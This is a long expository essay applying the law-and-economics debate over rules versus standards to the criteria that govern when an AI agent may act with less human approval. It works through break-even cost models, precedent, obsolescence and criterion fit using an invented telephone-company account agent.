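# Rules versus standards for AI deployment gates: the law-and-economics tradeoff

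## What deployment gates, rules and standards are

A deployment gate is a decision point that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before its use expands. Expansion could mean adding users, entering a new country, giving the system new tools, reducing human supervision, or switching to a more capable model. Someone must decide whether to allow the expansion, and needs a criterion for that decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes deployment as a governed stage with clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing a system.

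The people who draft such a criterion can fix its content in advance, for instance as a maximum number of errors in a test. They can also write something general, such as "acceptable risk", and leave its meaning to whoever has the evidence on the day. Lawyers call a criterion with content fixed in advance a rule. A criterion that gets its content only when somebody applies it is a standard. (Technical specifications, like those of the International Organization for Standardization, are standards in a different sense of the word.)

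Legislators have long faced the same choice with speed limits, pollution controls and professional licences. Since the 1970s, scholars in law and economics, who study the costs of laws and their effects on behaviour, have developed a theory of this choice. As Kaplow put it in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the theory starts from the premise that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

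### One gate, written two ways

Suppose a telephone company has built an AI agent to handle its customer accounts. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software. This one reads a customer's request, looks up the account and proposes an action, such as a refund, a change of address or a cancellation, which a clerk approves or rejects. The company now wants the agent to carry out ordinary requests without a clerk's approval. On the five-level scale in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, this is the step from "Act with Approval" to "Bounded Autonomous". At the new level, the agent may carry out a defined class of actions alone, and it hands a case back to a human when it reaches a set boundary.

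Engineers also use "gate" for a smaller kind of check. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews "approval gates", the points in an agent's working loop where a human confirms a single action beforehand, inspects it afterwards, or steps in when a risk signal appears. The clerk's click is an approval gate, while the deployment gate is the decision about whether to stop requiring those clicks.

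The company could write the criterion for that decision in either of these ways (the numbers are invented):

- As a rule: the agent may act without approval if it makes no more than two serious errors in a fixed test of 1,000 requests.
- As a standard: the agent may act without approval when the remaining risk to customers is acceptable.

Under the rule, the reviewer runs the test and counts. Under the standard, she may have the same test results, perhaps along with the clerks' rejection records and a report from people who tried to trick the agent. But she has to decide how much risk is acceptable for these customers before she can say whether the agent is within that limit.

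The rule works only if "serious error" is already clearly defined, and defining it takes work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) shows the kind of drafting required. Its checks for customer-service agents count a violation when an agent opens an account based on a name alone, skips a required security question, refunds more than the customer paid, or cancels something the customer didn't ask to cancel. Declining to cancel does not count as an unauthorised destructive action, even if the customer wanted the cancellation. Another check depends on whether the agent accepted identification too weak for the company's policy, so the check is only as definite as that policy.

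These definitions can greatly change the number of errors counted. *CXBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and telecommunications. It tested seven language models, checking whether each run reached the right outcome and whether the agent followed the required process. An agent can process the correct return and still break policy by not asking the customer to confirm. Of 840 runs, 69.29% passed on outcome, but only 13.81% passed on both outcome and process. The same runs therefore contain 258 failures under one definition of error and 724 under the other. If the company writes "two serious errors" without specifying which kind it means, it leaves the main decision to whoever counts them.

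### When the content arrives, and how much of it there is

Lawyers vary a good deal in how they use "rule" and "standard". Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines the difference purely by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content ex ante, before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content ex post, when judging what somebody did. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses speed limits as an example. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because the driver's speed alone decides the case. A law against driving faster "than is reasonable" is a standard. Under either law, the court must find out how fast the car was going. Under the standard, it must also look into the driving conditions and determine what the law required by deciding what speed was reasonable in them.

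Under this definition, whether a law is a rule or a standard depends on what people know in advance rather than on the law's wording. Kaplow's example is a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances into the water supply, which is worded so that a court must decide later which substances are hazardous. But if everyone expects the court to rely on a recent government study of the dangers, the ban works almost like a rule that incorporated the study's results. Similarly, if everyone at the telephone company knows that the reviewer finds the risk acceptable whenever an agent passes a particular test, then "acceptable risk" in practice means a passing score on that test, even if the policy document doesn't say so.

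Timing is separate from simplicity, although people often assume that rules are crude and standards are subtle. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) illustrates the difference with an official who wants commercial pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver offers three wordings. The first bars anyone from piloting a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third bars anyone who falls within a set of tables listing disqualifying combinations of experience, hours flown, age, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements.

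The birthday and the tables are both rules, because the official has decided everything before any particular pilot comes along. They differ in specificity, meaning how much detail the official fixed in advance. "Unreasonable risk" is a standard. Diver warns that its brevity may mislead, because an examiner judging whether a pilot's risk is reasonable may have to work through as many questions as the tables contain. But she may not have to consider that many. Kaplow observes that in an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions expert studies, and the court considers far less than it could. So a standard can be coarse or detailed in use, just as a rule can.

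| | Few factors count | Many factors count |
|---|---|---|
| **Content fixed in advance** | Pilots retire at 60. The account agent may make two serious errors in 1,000 test requests. | Medical tables decide which pilots retire. The account agent has a separate error limit for each type of action, sum of money and class of customer. |
| **Content worked out in the case** | An examiner forms a quick view of whether a pilot is an unreasonable risk. A manager skims the agent's test results and makes a call. | A medical board studies a pilot's full history. A panel weighs the agent's test results, rejection records and likely misuse. |

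Diver compares wordings like these on three qualities. A criterion is transparent when its words have a meaning that everyone concerned shares, accessible when people can apply it without much effort, and congruent when its results match its purpose. The sixtieth-birthday rule is very transparent and accessible but not very congruent, since it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. The tables might be both transparent and congruent, but they would be laborious to use. Diver doubts that any fourth wording escapes the tradeoff. If the rule allowed exceptions for robust sixty-year-olds, someone would have to define "robust", which would raise the same three problems.

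The birthday wording comes from a real rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, adopted in 1959. The FAA conceded that the available data did not identify any specific age at which flying became hazardous, and it picked 60 because it had no more defensible alternative. Fixing a criterion in advance therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a developer that writes "two serious errors" may be in much the same position as the FAA.

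### Between the poles

Most actual criteria mix rules and standards. Korobkin places them on a spectrum from the pure rule, which officials apply without variation, to the pure standard, which gives no fact a defined consequence. A speed limit is still recognisably a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who sped up to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital. It moves toward the middle as unpredictable excuses become more frequent, and it becomes a standard if courts enforce it only after reviewing all the circumstances of each case. Balancing tests, which list the factors that matter without giving their weights, are near the standard end. For example, the company might require the reviewer to consider error rates, the sums at stake and how easily staff can reverse a mistake. The agent's builders would then know what to collect evidence on, but not whether they will pass.

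A presumptive rule sets a default answer but lets the decision-maker depart from it when someone shows good reason. At the account agent's gate, a third serious error would block the release unless the developer could show, for example, that a faulty test had caused it.

The way a criterion is applied can move it along the spectrum without any change to its text. Congress had empowered the FAA to exempt pilots where this was in the public interest, so the agency could have treated age 60 as a presumption. But according to Diver, writing in 1983, it had refused every petition without a hearing, which kept the rule close to pure. Standards can also become more rule-like through precedent, when an earlier decision settles how similar cases are decided later. Korobkin gives the example of a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Suppose four courts each look at the question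 afresh and all decide that an apartment without heating isn't habitable. The law is then still a standard, and the courts simply agree about how to apply it. But if the second court treats the earlier ruling as having settled that no apartment without heating is ever habitable, the standard has acquired a rule about heating.

Recent proposals for AI agents are spread along the same line:

- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a rule for almost exactly the account agent's step: an action type can run unapproved once humans have approved roughly 95% of the agent's proposals of that type without modification, while irreversible or far-reaching actions always keep human approval. The figure comes from a single practitioner article, whose author stated the threshold without measuring it.
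- *Soei* (2026), a scheme for software-writing agents, also leans toward rules. It ties most levels of autonomy to measurements with set targets, and an agent drops back automatically if later results cross a threshold.
- *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) mixes the two forms. An agent moves up a tier in a given skill only with measured competence and a recorded human authorisation, but moves down automatically when quality degrades. Judgement can therefore hold an agent back, and nobody's judgement is needed to demote it.
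- *AI-GRACE* is the nearest to a standard, since it makes deployment depend on, among other things, an accountable decision to accept the residual risk.

Writers on AI regulation often use different terms for this spectrum. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts high-level principles, such as a requirement that AI systems "should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models under a prescribed protocol. Its "principle" is close to what lawyers call a standard. Its scale measures how specific a requirement is, while Kaplow's measures when the requirement's content is decided. The two scales usually agree at the extremes, because a requirement as general as "safe and secure" leaves nearly all its content for someone to supply later.

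### After the drafting but before the harm

The phrase "ex post" is ambiguous when applied to a gate. In the speed-limit case, a standard gets its content after the conduct, because the driver learns only in court whether the speed was reasonable. At a gate, the company drafts its criterion, builds and tests the agent, and gives the evidence to the reviewer, who then decides what "acceptable" means before any release. The standard therefore gets its content after the drafting but before any harm. The company may waste money on an agent that it cannot release, but it doesn't have to expose customers to the agent to find out what the standard requires.

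A separate literature covers when the law intervenes. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) classified enforcement methods partly by this timing. His later *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) distinguishes intervention before an act, after an act but regardless of harm, and after harm. Requiring a restaurant to pass a safety inspection before it opens, or a company to get authorisation before it runs a nuclear plant, is intervention before the act. A speeding ticket comes after the act, whether or not anyone got hurt. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, applies only after harm.

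This classification is independent of the choice between rules and standards. A restaurant inspector can use a checklist of temperatures and distances or judge whether the kitchen is clean enough. A court hearing a crash case can ask whether the driver exceeded the speed limit or whether the driver was careless. A deployment gate intervenes at the same stage as a restaurant inspection, whether its criterion is a rule or a standard.

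Much of the economic theory is about regulating conduct, like the driver's, and needs adjusting for licences, like the restaurant's. Kaplow argues that because a licensing decision directly controls future activity, precision at the moment of decision is worth more than usual, and it may matter less whether the applicant knew the details of the law beforehand. This fits Diver's earlier observation that policymakers tend to write less transparent criteria for issuing licences than for prohibiting conduct. He explains the difference by the purpose of a licence, which is mainly to help officials predict how an applicant will behave. The account agent's gate also requires a prediction. The agent's errors in a test harm nobody, and they matter to the reviewer only as evidence of what it will do with real accounts.

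Often the developer itself makes that prediction, through a manager or an internal committee, so the organisation that wants the release also decides what "acceptable" means. Where the law requires a permit, a regulator decides, as the restaurant inspector does. A court may later have to decide whether the release was reasonable, for example if the agent, now unsupervised, cuts off a line that a customer's medical alarm depends on and the customer is injured. The company's having stayed within its own limit of two errors wouldn't necessarily settle that question. The court would also have evidence that the developer and the regulator lacked, because harm, as Shavell points out, is itself evidence of how dangerous an act was.

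## The cost of deciding in advance and the cost of deciding each time

A rule costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply, so which is cheaper for a deployment gate depends largely on how many reviews take place before the criterion has to change.

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that legislators should choose the form of a law by its total cost, including the costs of writing and applying it. They expected more rules where people behave in similar ways. Kaplow's 1992 article turned the cost comparison into a short algebraic model.

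### Kaplow's model

Suppose a lawmaker is considering an act that sometimes causes harm, such as pouring a solvent down a drain, and that n people might do it. Each of them can pay for advice on what the law requires, and each has a probability p of ending up in an enforcement proceeding. Three differences in cost matter:

- k is how much more the lawmaker spends drafting a rule than drafting a standard (the specification cost).
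- c is how much more each person spends on advice under a standard than under a rule.
- e is how much more each proceeding costs under a standard than under a rule.

The lawmaker incurs cost k once, each of the n people incurs cost c once, and the extra cost e arises in about np proceedings.

Kaplow works through three cases. In the first, people take advice whether the law is a rule or a standard. They therefore know what it requires in either form, behave the same way and cause the same amount of harm. Harm drops out of the comparison, which leaves only the legal costs. If no decision serves as a precedent for later ones, a rule costs more than a standard when

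k > nc + npe

In the second case, nobody pays for advice under either form, so c disappears. Everyone acts on the same uninformed guess, so conduct is again identical. A rule now costs more when k > npe. Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, a commentary on Kaplow's model, explains that if accidents will be few and the courts can evaluate them efficiently, the legislature shouldn't bother researching the harm in advance.

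The third case, in which people find it worthwhile to look up a rule but not to predict how a court would apply a standard, is the most favourable to rules. Under the rule, each person spends an amount a on advice that they wouldn't have spent under the standard. In return, some avoid harmful acts they would otherwise have committed, and others go ahead with harmless acts they would have been afraid to try. If the average gain from this better conduct is g, a rule costs more only when k > npe + n(g − a), ignoring the effect of better conduct on the number of proceedings.

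The benefit of advice, g, is normally larger than its cost, a, because people buy advice only when they expect it to be worth the price. But advice that is worth buying for them may not be worth it for society. Kaplow finds that private and social interests in buying advice coincide in the simplest setting, where people pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable mistakes. These interests can differ if, for instance, people use the advice to get around the law.

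A real population will contain all three sorts of people, so the lawmaker would have to estimate the size of each group. In general, though, rules do well when the same situation comes up often. Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners disposing of their fluids. There are many small shops, few of which could work out the environmental effects themselves, and it would be wasteful for each to commission its own study. But if hardly anyone uses a substance, most of the scenarios a detailed rule would cover may never occur.

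Court records are a poor guide to how often a given kind of situation arises. A rule may guide thousands of people who never go to court because they comply or settle their disputes. Negligence cases are common, but some types involve situations so unusual that writing a rule for them in advance would not have made sense.

### Break-even at a gate

At a deployment gate, nobody waits to see whether a dispute arises. Every expansion gets a review, so p = 1 and the condition for a rule to cost more becomes

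k > n(c + e)

where n is now the number of expansions that the criterion will govern.

Kaplow built the model for conduct, though, and a gate works like a licence. For licences, he says, the distinction between setting the law's content beforehand and setting it afterwards "may be moot", because either way there is a definitive answer before the activity has any effect. But he thinks a similar question remains about whether officials should settle a whole class of cases at once or decide the same issue each time it comes up. The inequality above is one way to answer that question.

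Suppose, with invented numbers, that the telephone company needs 1,000 more hours to draft a rule for its account agent ("no more than two serious errors in 1,000 test requests") than to draft a standard ("acceptable risk"). For the rule, staff have to define a serious error, collect realistic requests and study past complaints to decide how many errors customers should have to put up with. The standard avoids that work but takes 100 extra hours at each expansion. The agent's builders spend 20 of them guessing what evidence the reviewers will want, and the reviewers spend the other 80 deciding what "acceptable" means this time. Running the tests takes the same time under both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

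So k = 1,000 and c + e = 100, which means the rule and the standard break even at 10 expansions. The standard saves the company 600 hours if it expects only four expansions, while the rule saves 1,500 hours if it expects 25.

A rule breaks even after fewer releases when every release is reviewed. If only one release in a hundred led to a proceeding, as might happen under an ordinary liability law, the standard would take 20 more hours of guessing per release than the rule, plus an average of 0.8 more hours of adjudication. The rule would then break even at about 48 releases instead of 10.

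The count of reviews may also understate how often people use a rule. Some teams will read the limit of two errors, see that their design can't meet it, and drop or change the design before asking for a review. Under the standard, the same teams might finish building and only learn at the gate that the design fails. This is a milder form of Kaplow's third case, and it adds to the rule's advantage.

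However, the calculation assumes that the rule and the standard would allow the same expansions. If the rule blocks good releases or admits dangerous ones, the resulting losses could far outweigh the 1,500 hours saved.

### Reusing earlier decisions

Kaplow's inequality assumes that reviewers decide each case from scratch. In practice they would probably treat their earlier decisions as precedents, so the standard would gradually become more like a rule.

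Suppose that once the reviewers have decided one expansion, they can decide any similar one in as few hours as under a rule. The extra 100 hours then arise only once for each kind of expansion, so the company should count kinds of expansion rather than individual expansions. If m is the number of kinds, a rule takes more hours in total when k > m(c + e).

Suppose the company plans 20 expansions. If they are all rollouts of the same agent to similar groups of customers, the standard takes 100 extra hours, compared with 1,000 for the rule. If they fall into four kinds (more customers, larger refunds, a new language, a new underlying model), the standard takes 400. But if every expansion involves different questions, precedent saves no time, the standard takes 2,000 extra hours, and the rule again takes less time. This assumes that the 1,000 hours of drafting covered all 20 situations, which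 is generous because the drafters would have had to foresee them.

Precedent helps most when expansions resemble each other, but those are also the cases where a rule would have been easiest to write. Its advantage over a rule is that reviewers only have to think about situations that occur.

The 100 hours may be too low, though, because a decision that will govern many later cases deserves more care than one that governs a single case. If the reviewers spend 250 extra hours on the first expansion of each kind, four kinds take 1,000 extra hours, as many as the rule. Kaplow argues that whoever sets a precedent has to do the work of formulating a rule anyway, and that everyone goes without guidance until then. The best argument for waiting is that more information may arrive, but he observes that courts set many precedents knowing little more than they did at the start. A single case supplies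 only one data point, and commissioning a study may be a better way to learn. The case for waiting is somewhat stronger for a gate than for a court, because the company can monitor each release and learn from thousands of live requests before it considers the next one.

Precedents also become less useful over time. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, treat past decisions as a capital stock, like a factory's machines, that provides information and depreciates as conditions arise that the earlier judges didn't foresee. If the telephone company replaces the language model inside its agent, last year's finding that the old agent could safely handle refunds may be very weak evidence about the new one, even though the two have the same name and tools.

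An organisation might try to prevent precedents from forming, so that each case gets fresh judgement. The US Supreme Court sometimes does this by forbidding lower courts to turn its standards into rules. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, mostly opposes this practice. He accepts that it is useful in some circumstances, but argues that it excludes lower courts from lawmaking and so makes it harder for the Supreme Court to refine its own standards. A company that told its reviewers to ignore all earlier decisions would also find it harder to refine its standards, and would again have to spend the full 100 hours on every expansion.

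### Criteria that go out of date

The discussion so far has assumed that a rule lasts as long as it is needed. But a rule can become less suited to its purpose as the thing it regulates changes, which economists call obsolescence. Ehrlich and Posner pointed out that a changing environment forces lawmakers to revise laws more often, and that this affects detailed rules more than general ones. Fon and Parisi credit them with this idea in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*. Their own model explicitly makes the best level of detail depend on the rate of change, which they say existing models had not done.

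In this model, the lawmaker chooses a level of specificity, s, from a continuous range rather than picking either a rule or a standard. N is how often people apply the law, and ω (omega) is the expected rate of obsolescence. The lawmaker chooses s to maximise

N·V(s, ω) − F(s) − N·C(s)

V is the average value of the law per application, F is the fixed cost of drafting it, and C is the cost of adjudicating one case. Fon and Parisi assume that detail makes a law more valuable, but with diminishing returns, and that each further detail costs more to draft than the one before. They also assume that detail lowers the cost of adjudicating a case, again with diminishing returns, and that faster obsolescence lowers both the value of the law and the value that extra detail adds.

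At the best level of specificity, one more bit of detail is worth exactly what it costs to draft. With subscripts for the effect of a small increase in s, the condition is

N·(Vₛ − Cₛ) = Fₛ

The right-hand side is the cost of drafting the extra detail. On the left, Vₛ is the value the detail adds per use. Cₛ is negative because detail lowers the cost of a case, so subtracting it adds the saving per use. Multiplying by N gives the total benefit.

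If N rises, the left-hand side grows and the lawmaker should add detail until the two sides are equal again. The best level of specificity therefore rises with frequency, which is Kaplow's result in continuous form. If ω rises, extra detail is worth less per use, so the left-hand side shrinks and the best level of specificity falls.

The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that obsolescence affects detailed rules most, so the model isn't independent evidence for it. The assumption is still plausible. A duty to take reasonable care, for example, names no particular technology, so it can survive major technological change.

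When the number of disputes (N) and the rate at which the subject changes (ω) rise together, they have opposite effects on the value of detail, and Fon and Parisi show that the net effect is indeterminate. They describe such a field as a "booming area of the law". Whether the lawmaker should add or remove detail depends on how much each quantity has risen and how strongly each affects the value of detail.

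Fon and Parisi add three more variables, all of which have counterparts at a deployment gate. The first is the difficulty of fitting a new provision into existing law, which makes less detail preferable. If five committees must approve every change to a company's deployment criteria, those criteria should probably contain fewer numbers. The second is how specialised the courts are. In their model, more detail is better for specialised courts, but only because they assume that specialists get more out of it. Specialists might just as easily need less detail, since they already know the field. The third is complexity, which makes rules harder to write and cases harder to decide, so its net effect is again indeterminate.

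As evidence, Fon and Parisi count the provisions in European civil codes, which collect a country's private law. On property, the French code of 1804 has 194 provisions, the Italian code of 1865 has 278, and the German code of 1900 has 442. Fon and Parisi argue that the end of feudalism had left French property law in flux, so detailed rules would have dated quickly, and that later drafters could include more detail because the law had settled. On torts, the law of compensation for injuries, the French and Italian codes have five provisions each, the German code has 30, and a draft European code of 2004 has 62. Fon and Parisi attribute the early brevity to the industrial revolution, which had made older, fact-specific rules obsolete, and the later detail to slower change in how accidents happen.

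This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence. The number of provisions is a rough measure of specificity, and Fon and Parisi measure neither N nor ω. They infer the rate of change from history after seeing the counts, and they call the evidence anecdotal. Some of it also fits poorly. They say that agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, became more detailed as commerce stabilised. The draft European code has 48 provisions on agency, compared with 17 in the German code, but the draft Israeli code of 2004 has only 14.

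### How long a rule must last

We can now add time to the account agent's break-even calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that the company makes 20 expansions a year and must spend 1,000 hours redrafting its rule from scratch whenever the rule stops fitting. These figures leave out precedent.

| The criterion stays valid for | Expansions it governs | Extra hours for the rule | Extra hours for the standard | Cheaper form |
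|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 1,000 | 500 | Standard |
| 6 months | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 12 months | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Rule |

For this company, the choice depends on whether scores on its test keep their meaning for more than six months, which is an empirical question.

The table understates the value of rules in one respect, because few organisations discard a whole rule when part of it becomes outdated. Kaplow notes that legislators write tax codes in great detail and revise them often. A rule is less valuable if it is likely to be revised, but it still gives useful guidance in the meantime. He also doubts that heavily rule-governed fields change more slowly than fields under a standard such as negligence.

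Suppose the first version of the company's rule takes 1,000 hours but each revision takes only 300, because the definition of a serious error stays the same and only the test requests and the limit need work. If each version lasts three months, the company needs four in the first year, which take 1,900 hours in total, compared with 2,000 for the standard. The rule takes slightly less time in the first year and clearly less in later years, when four revisions take 1,200 hours.

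Faster change strengthens the case for standards only if it shortens the lifetime of criteria by a larger factor than it raises the rate of expansion. This is because the break-even condition depends on how many expansions each version of a criterion governs, which is the rate of expansion multiplied by the criterion's lifetime. Suppose everything speeds up twofold, so that the company makes 40 expansions a year instead of 20 and a rule lasts six months instead of 12. Each version still governs 20 expansions. Rules now take 2,000 hours a year instead of 1,000, but a standard would take 4,000 instead of 2,000, so rules still take half as many hours. Neither Kaplow nor Fon and Parisi draw this conclusion. It is an inference from combining their two models, and it holds only if the hours needed to draft a rule and to carry out each review stay the same as things speed up.

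It also leaves out the time that drafting takes. If three people need two months to write the rule, and the evidence behind it is already ageing as they write, a rule with a 12-month life is useful for only ten months and governs about 17 expansions. If the speed doubles, the rule is useful for four months and governs about 13. If it doubles again, the rule is useful for one month and governs about seven, which is below the break-even point of 10, so the standard becomes the better choice. Speed can therefore make a rule worse than a standard, but it does so because drafting takes up more of the rule's life, and a company that drafts faster can delay the point at which this happens.

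### Where would the numbers come from?

The invented figures make choosing between a rule and a standard look easier than it is. Eric Posner lists what a legislature would have to know to use Kaplow's model: the cost of drafting a rule, the cost of enforcing a standard, the price of legal advice, the expected harm, and the probability of an accident both when people know the law and when they don't. Even after using all this information to choose a rule or a standard, the legislature would still have to decide what the law should say.

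Economists usually reply that a model is useful if it helps people focus on the right variables, even when nobody can measure them exactly. Posner generally accepts this reply but thinks it may fail here, because the model is meant to reduce the cost of making decisions, and using it is itself a costly decision. The legislature could make rough guesses or commission studies, but choosing between them is another decision with its own costs, and so on without end.

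He argues that if the legislature learns everything relevant from its studies, it also learns the best content for the law, so it should enact a rule and would never have a reason to write a standard. If it learns only which form to choose, it needed some earlier reason to think the studies were worth commissioning, and the regress returns. Relying on background knowledge doesn't obviously help, because it is unclear why legislators would know enough to choose between a rule and a standard but not enough to write the rule.

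The telephone company can estimate k, c and e from staff timesheets and n from its release plan. These estimates give it a fairly good basis for choosing between a rule and a standard for its gate, even if it doesn't yet know how many errors customers should have to tolerate, which is the hard part of writing the rule. A legislature regulating strangers may not be able to separate the choice of form from the content in this way.

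The regress is also less of a problem when the value of making the right decision is limited. Suppose the company thinks its criterion is equally likely to govern five expansions or 20. Writing the rule takes 1,000 extra hours either way, while writing the standard takes 500 or 2,000, an average of 1,250, so the company should write the rule. With a perfect forecast, it would choose the standard for five expansions and the rule for 20, which would lower the average to 750 hours. A study of the question is therefore worth at most 250 hours, and a study of whether to do that study is worth even less, so at some point the company should just guess.

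This reply addresses only staff time, not the value of better conduct in Kaplow's third case or the harm from a bad release, and those could easily matter more.

Posner's second objection is that lawmakers don't behave as they do in the model. Courts follow earlier decisions when the facts look similar enough, and fall back on a standard when a case is new. Legislatures copy older statutes, other countries' laws and the common law. He allows that copying might produce the same laws as optimising, if legislatures revise the laws that visibly go wrong and the good ones spread, but he warns of lags. Lags matter a good deal for gates, since a company that copies another company's criterion may be copying a number that suited last year's system. However, Posner is objecting to the model as a description of what lawmakers do, and Kaplow offers the model mainly as advice.

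### If machines could write the rules

Technology might even make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicts a new form of law called the micro-directive. Lawmakers would state a complex goal, and machines would use prediction to translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". Casey and Niblett think people would get the certainty of a rule and the fit of a standard without the costs of either.

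In Kaplow's terms, the claim is that k will fall sharply. If software could draft the account agent's rule in 100 hours instead of 1,000, the rule would break even at the first expansion. Obsolescence would also matter much less, because the company could generate a new rule whenever the old one stopped fitting, so even a criterion that lasted only a month might be worth writing down.

However, easier prediction also helps people who have to work with standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers make law easier to search and legal outcomes easier to predict. Standards can adapt as courts apply them to new facts, but their main drawback is uncertainty. Better prediction reduces that uncertainty without making standards less adaptable, so on this view computation may favour standards. In the model, it lowers c, and it may also lower e if reviewers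 use the same tools.

Both arguments can be right, because the break-even point is the ratio of k to c + e. If software cuts the costs of drafting a rule and applying a standard to a tenth, the company still breaks even at 10 expansions, though it spends less under either form. Casey and Niblett's argument holds only if the cost of drafting falls much faster than the cost of judging. It isn't obvious that it will, since a program that could predict which expansions are dangerous would be about as useful to a reviewer deciding a single case as to someone drafting a rule for all of them.

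Their proposal still requires somebody to state the goal. A machine can turn "no more than this much expected loss to customers" into separate limits for refunds, address changes and cancellations, but a person has to choose the amount. If the company specifies only that risk must be "acceptable", either the machine has to set the limit or the reviewers have to judge what is acceptable, which means applying a standard again. The predictions also need data. The company would have plenty for the twentieth rollout of a familiar agent, but almost none for the first agent with a new power, such as changing the bank account that receives refunds. It would still have to do the work of finding out what could go wrong, whatever form the criterion took.

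## Poor fit, avoidance and uncertainty

The break-even calculation assumed that a rule and a standard would allow the same expansions, but usually they won't.

### How well a criterion fits

A criterion is over-inclusive if it blocks expansions that should be allowed given its purpose, and under-inclusive if it allows expansions that should be blocked. The telephone company's limit of two serious errors in 1,000 test requests could be both. It could block an agent whose three errors were refunds a few dollars too large, and pass an agent whose only error was giving a thief control of a customer's account.

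Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, found that existing definitions of AI are too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. Many definitions cover any system that can achieve goals in the world, which includes game-playing programs that clearly don't need regulating. The same definitions exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably identify pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goals.

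In Diver's terms, these are failures of congruence. A rule can have his other two qualities, transparency and accessibility, and still fit poorly. For example, a rule barring anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from being a pilot would be perfectly transparent but indefensible.

Diver suggests measuring all three by asking a sample of the people who will use a criterion to apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match the rulemaker's intent measures congruence, agreement among respondents measures transparency, and the time they take measures accessibility. He thinks these measures would be expensive and only approximate. But a company with a file of past releases could do something similar fairly cheaply by asking ten reviewers to apply a draft criterion to 30 old agents whose later behaviour it already knows.

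Such a trial might well show that the standard fits badly too. Reviewers can misread a phrase like "acceptable risk" or misjudge the evidence, even when the phrase seems to match the gate's purpose exactly. Diver says that making a criterion more transparent may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication". Reviewers who had been getting cases wrong under a sound standard would instead be faithfully applying a rule whose content the drafters got wrong.

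Kaplow objects more broadly to the claim that rules fit worse than standards. He thinks people who make this claim usually compare a simple rule with a complex standard, although either can be simple or complex. For example, a legislature that knows rain matters can write a lower speed limit for wet roads. A fair comparison would therefore use the same list of factors for both.

That answers the objection only where the drafters know the factors beforehand. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that becomes cheaper. A rule that manufacturers needn't install it may become wrong as the price falls, while a duty to install whatever precautions are worth their cost remains right. The drafters could have tied the rule to the device's price, but only if they had expected the price to change.

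Diver points out that agreeing on a text gets harder as the number of participants and the distance between their values grow. This is one reason committees often end up with vague criteria even when they know the relevant factors. A sales manager and a security engineer may both sign a policy that says "acceptable risk" when they would never agree on how many errors to allow, which leaves the reviewers to settle the disagreement.

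### A hundred expansions

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company will consider 100 proposed expansions, of which 10 are unsafe. It can use a score limit or a review panel, and we assume it knows in advance how each would perform.

| | Unsafe expansions allowed | Safe expansions blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score limit** | 1 of 10 | 18 of 90 | H + 18D |
| **Review panel** | 2 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 2H + 5D + R |

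H is the average loss from releasing an unsafe agent, D is the loss from delaying a safe one, and R is the panel's total extra cost over the 100 reviews, after subtracting what the company saves by not drafting a limit. The panel is better only if 2H + 5D + R is less than H + 18D, which simplifies to

H + R < 13D

The score limit looks clumsy because 18 of the 27 expansions it blocks were safe. It makes 19 mistakes in all, compared with the panel's seven. If asked about their experience, the teams would complain far more about the limit than about the panel.

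But with the staff costs from the earlier break-even calculation, in which a standard took 100 extra hours per expansion and the rule took 1,000 extra hours to draft, R is 9,000 hours. If delaying a safe agent costs the company as much as 1,000 hours of work, 13D is 13,000 hours. The clumsy limit is then better than the panel once an unsafe release costs more than 4,000 hours, which is only four times the cost of a delay.

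If H is more than 13 times D, the panel is worse even if it works for free. If H is very large, because the harm is irreversible or affects a great many people, the number of unsafe expansions allowed is the only figure in the table that matters much. That favours the limit in this example because the limit allowed fewer, but it doesn't favour rules in general. If the panel had allowed one unsafe expansion and the limit two, a very large H would have favoured the panel just as strongly.

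This depends heavily on a number that the company would probably know only roughly. The example has only ten unsafe expansions, so the difference between missing one and missing two could easily be luck. H is also an average. If one of the ten could do a hundred times as much harm as the others, the harm would depend mostly on whether that one gets through, which the error counts don't show.

The comparison also mixes the form of the criterion with its strictness. Suppose the company told the panel to be more cautious, and the panel then allowed only one unsafe expansion but blocked 15 safe ones. This stricter panel is better if R is less than 3D. With R at 9,000 hours and D at 1,000, the limit is still better, but now only because it takes less work to run. Kaplow's complaint applies here too, since much of the limit's apparent safety advantage came from comparing a strict rule with a lenient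 standard.

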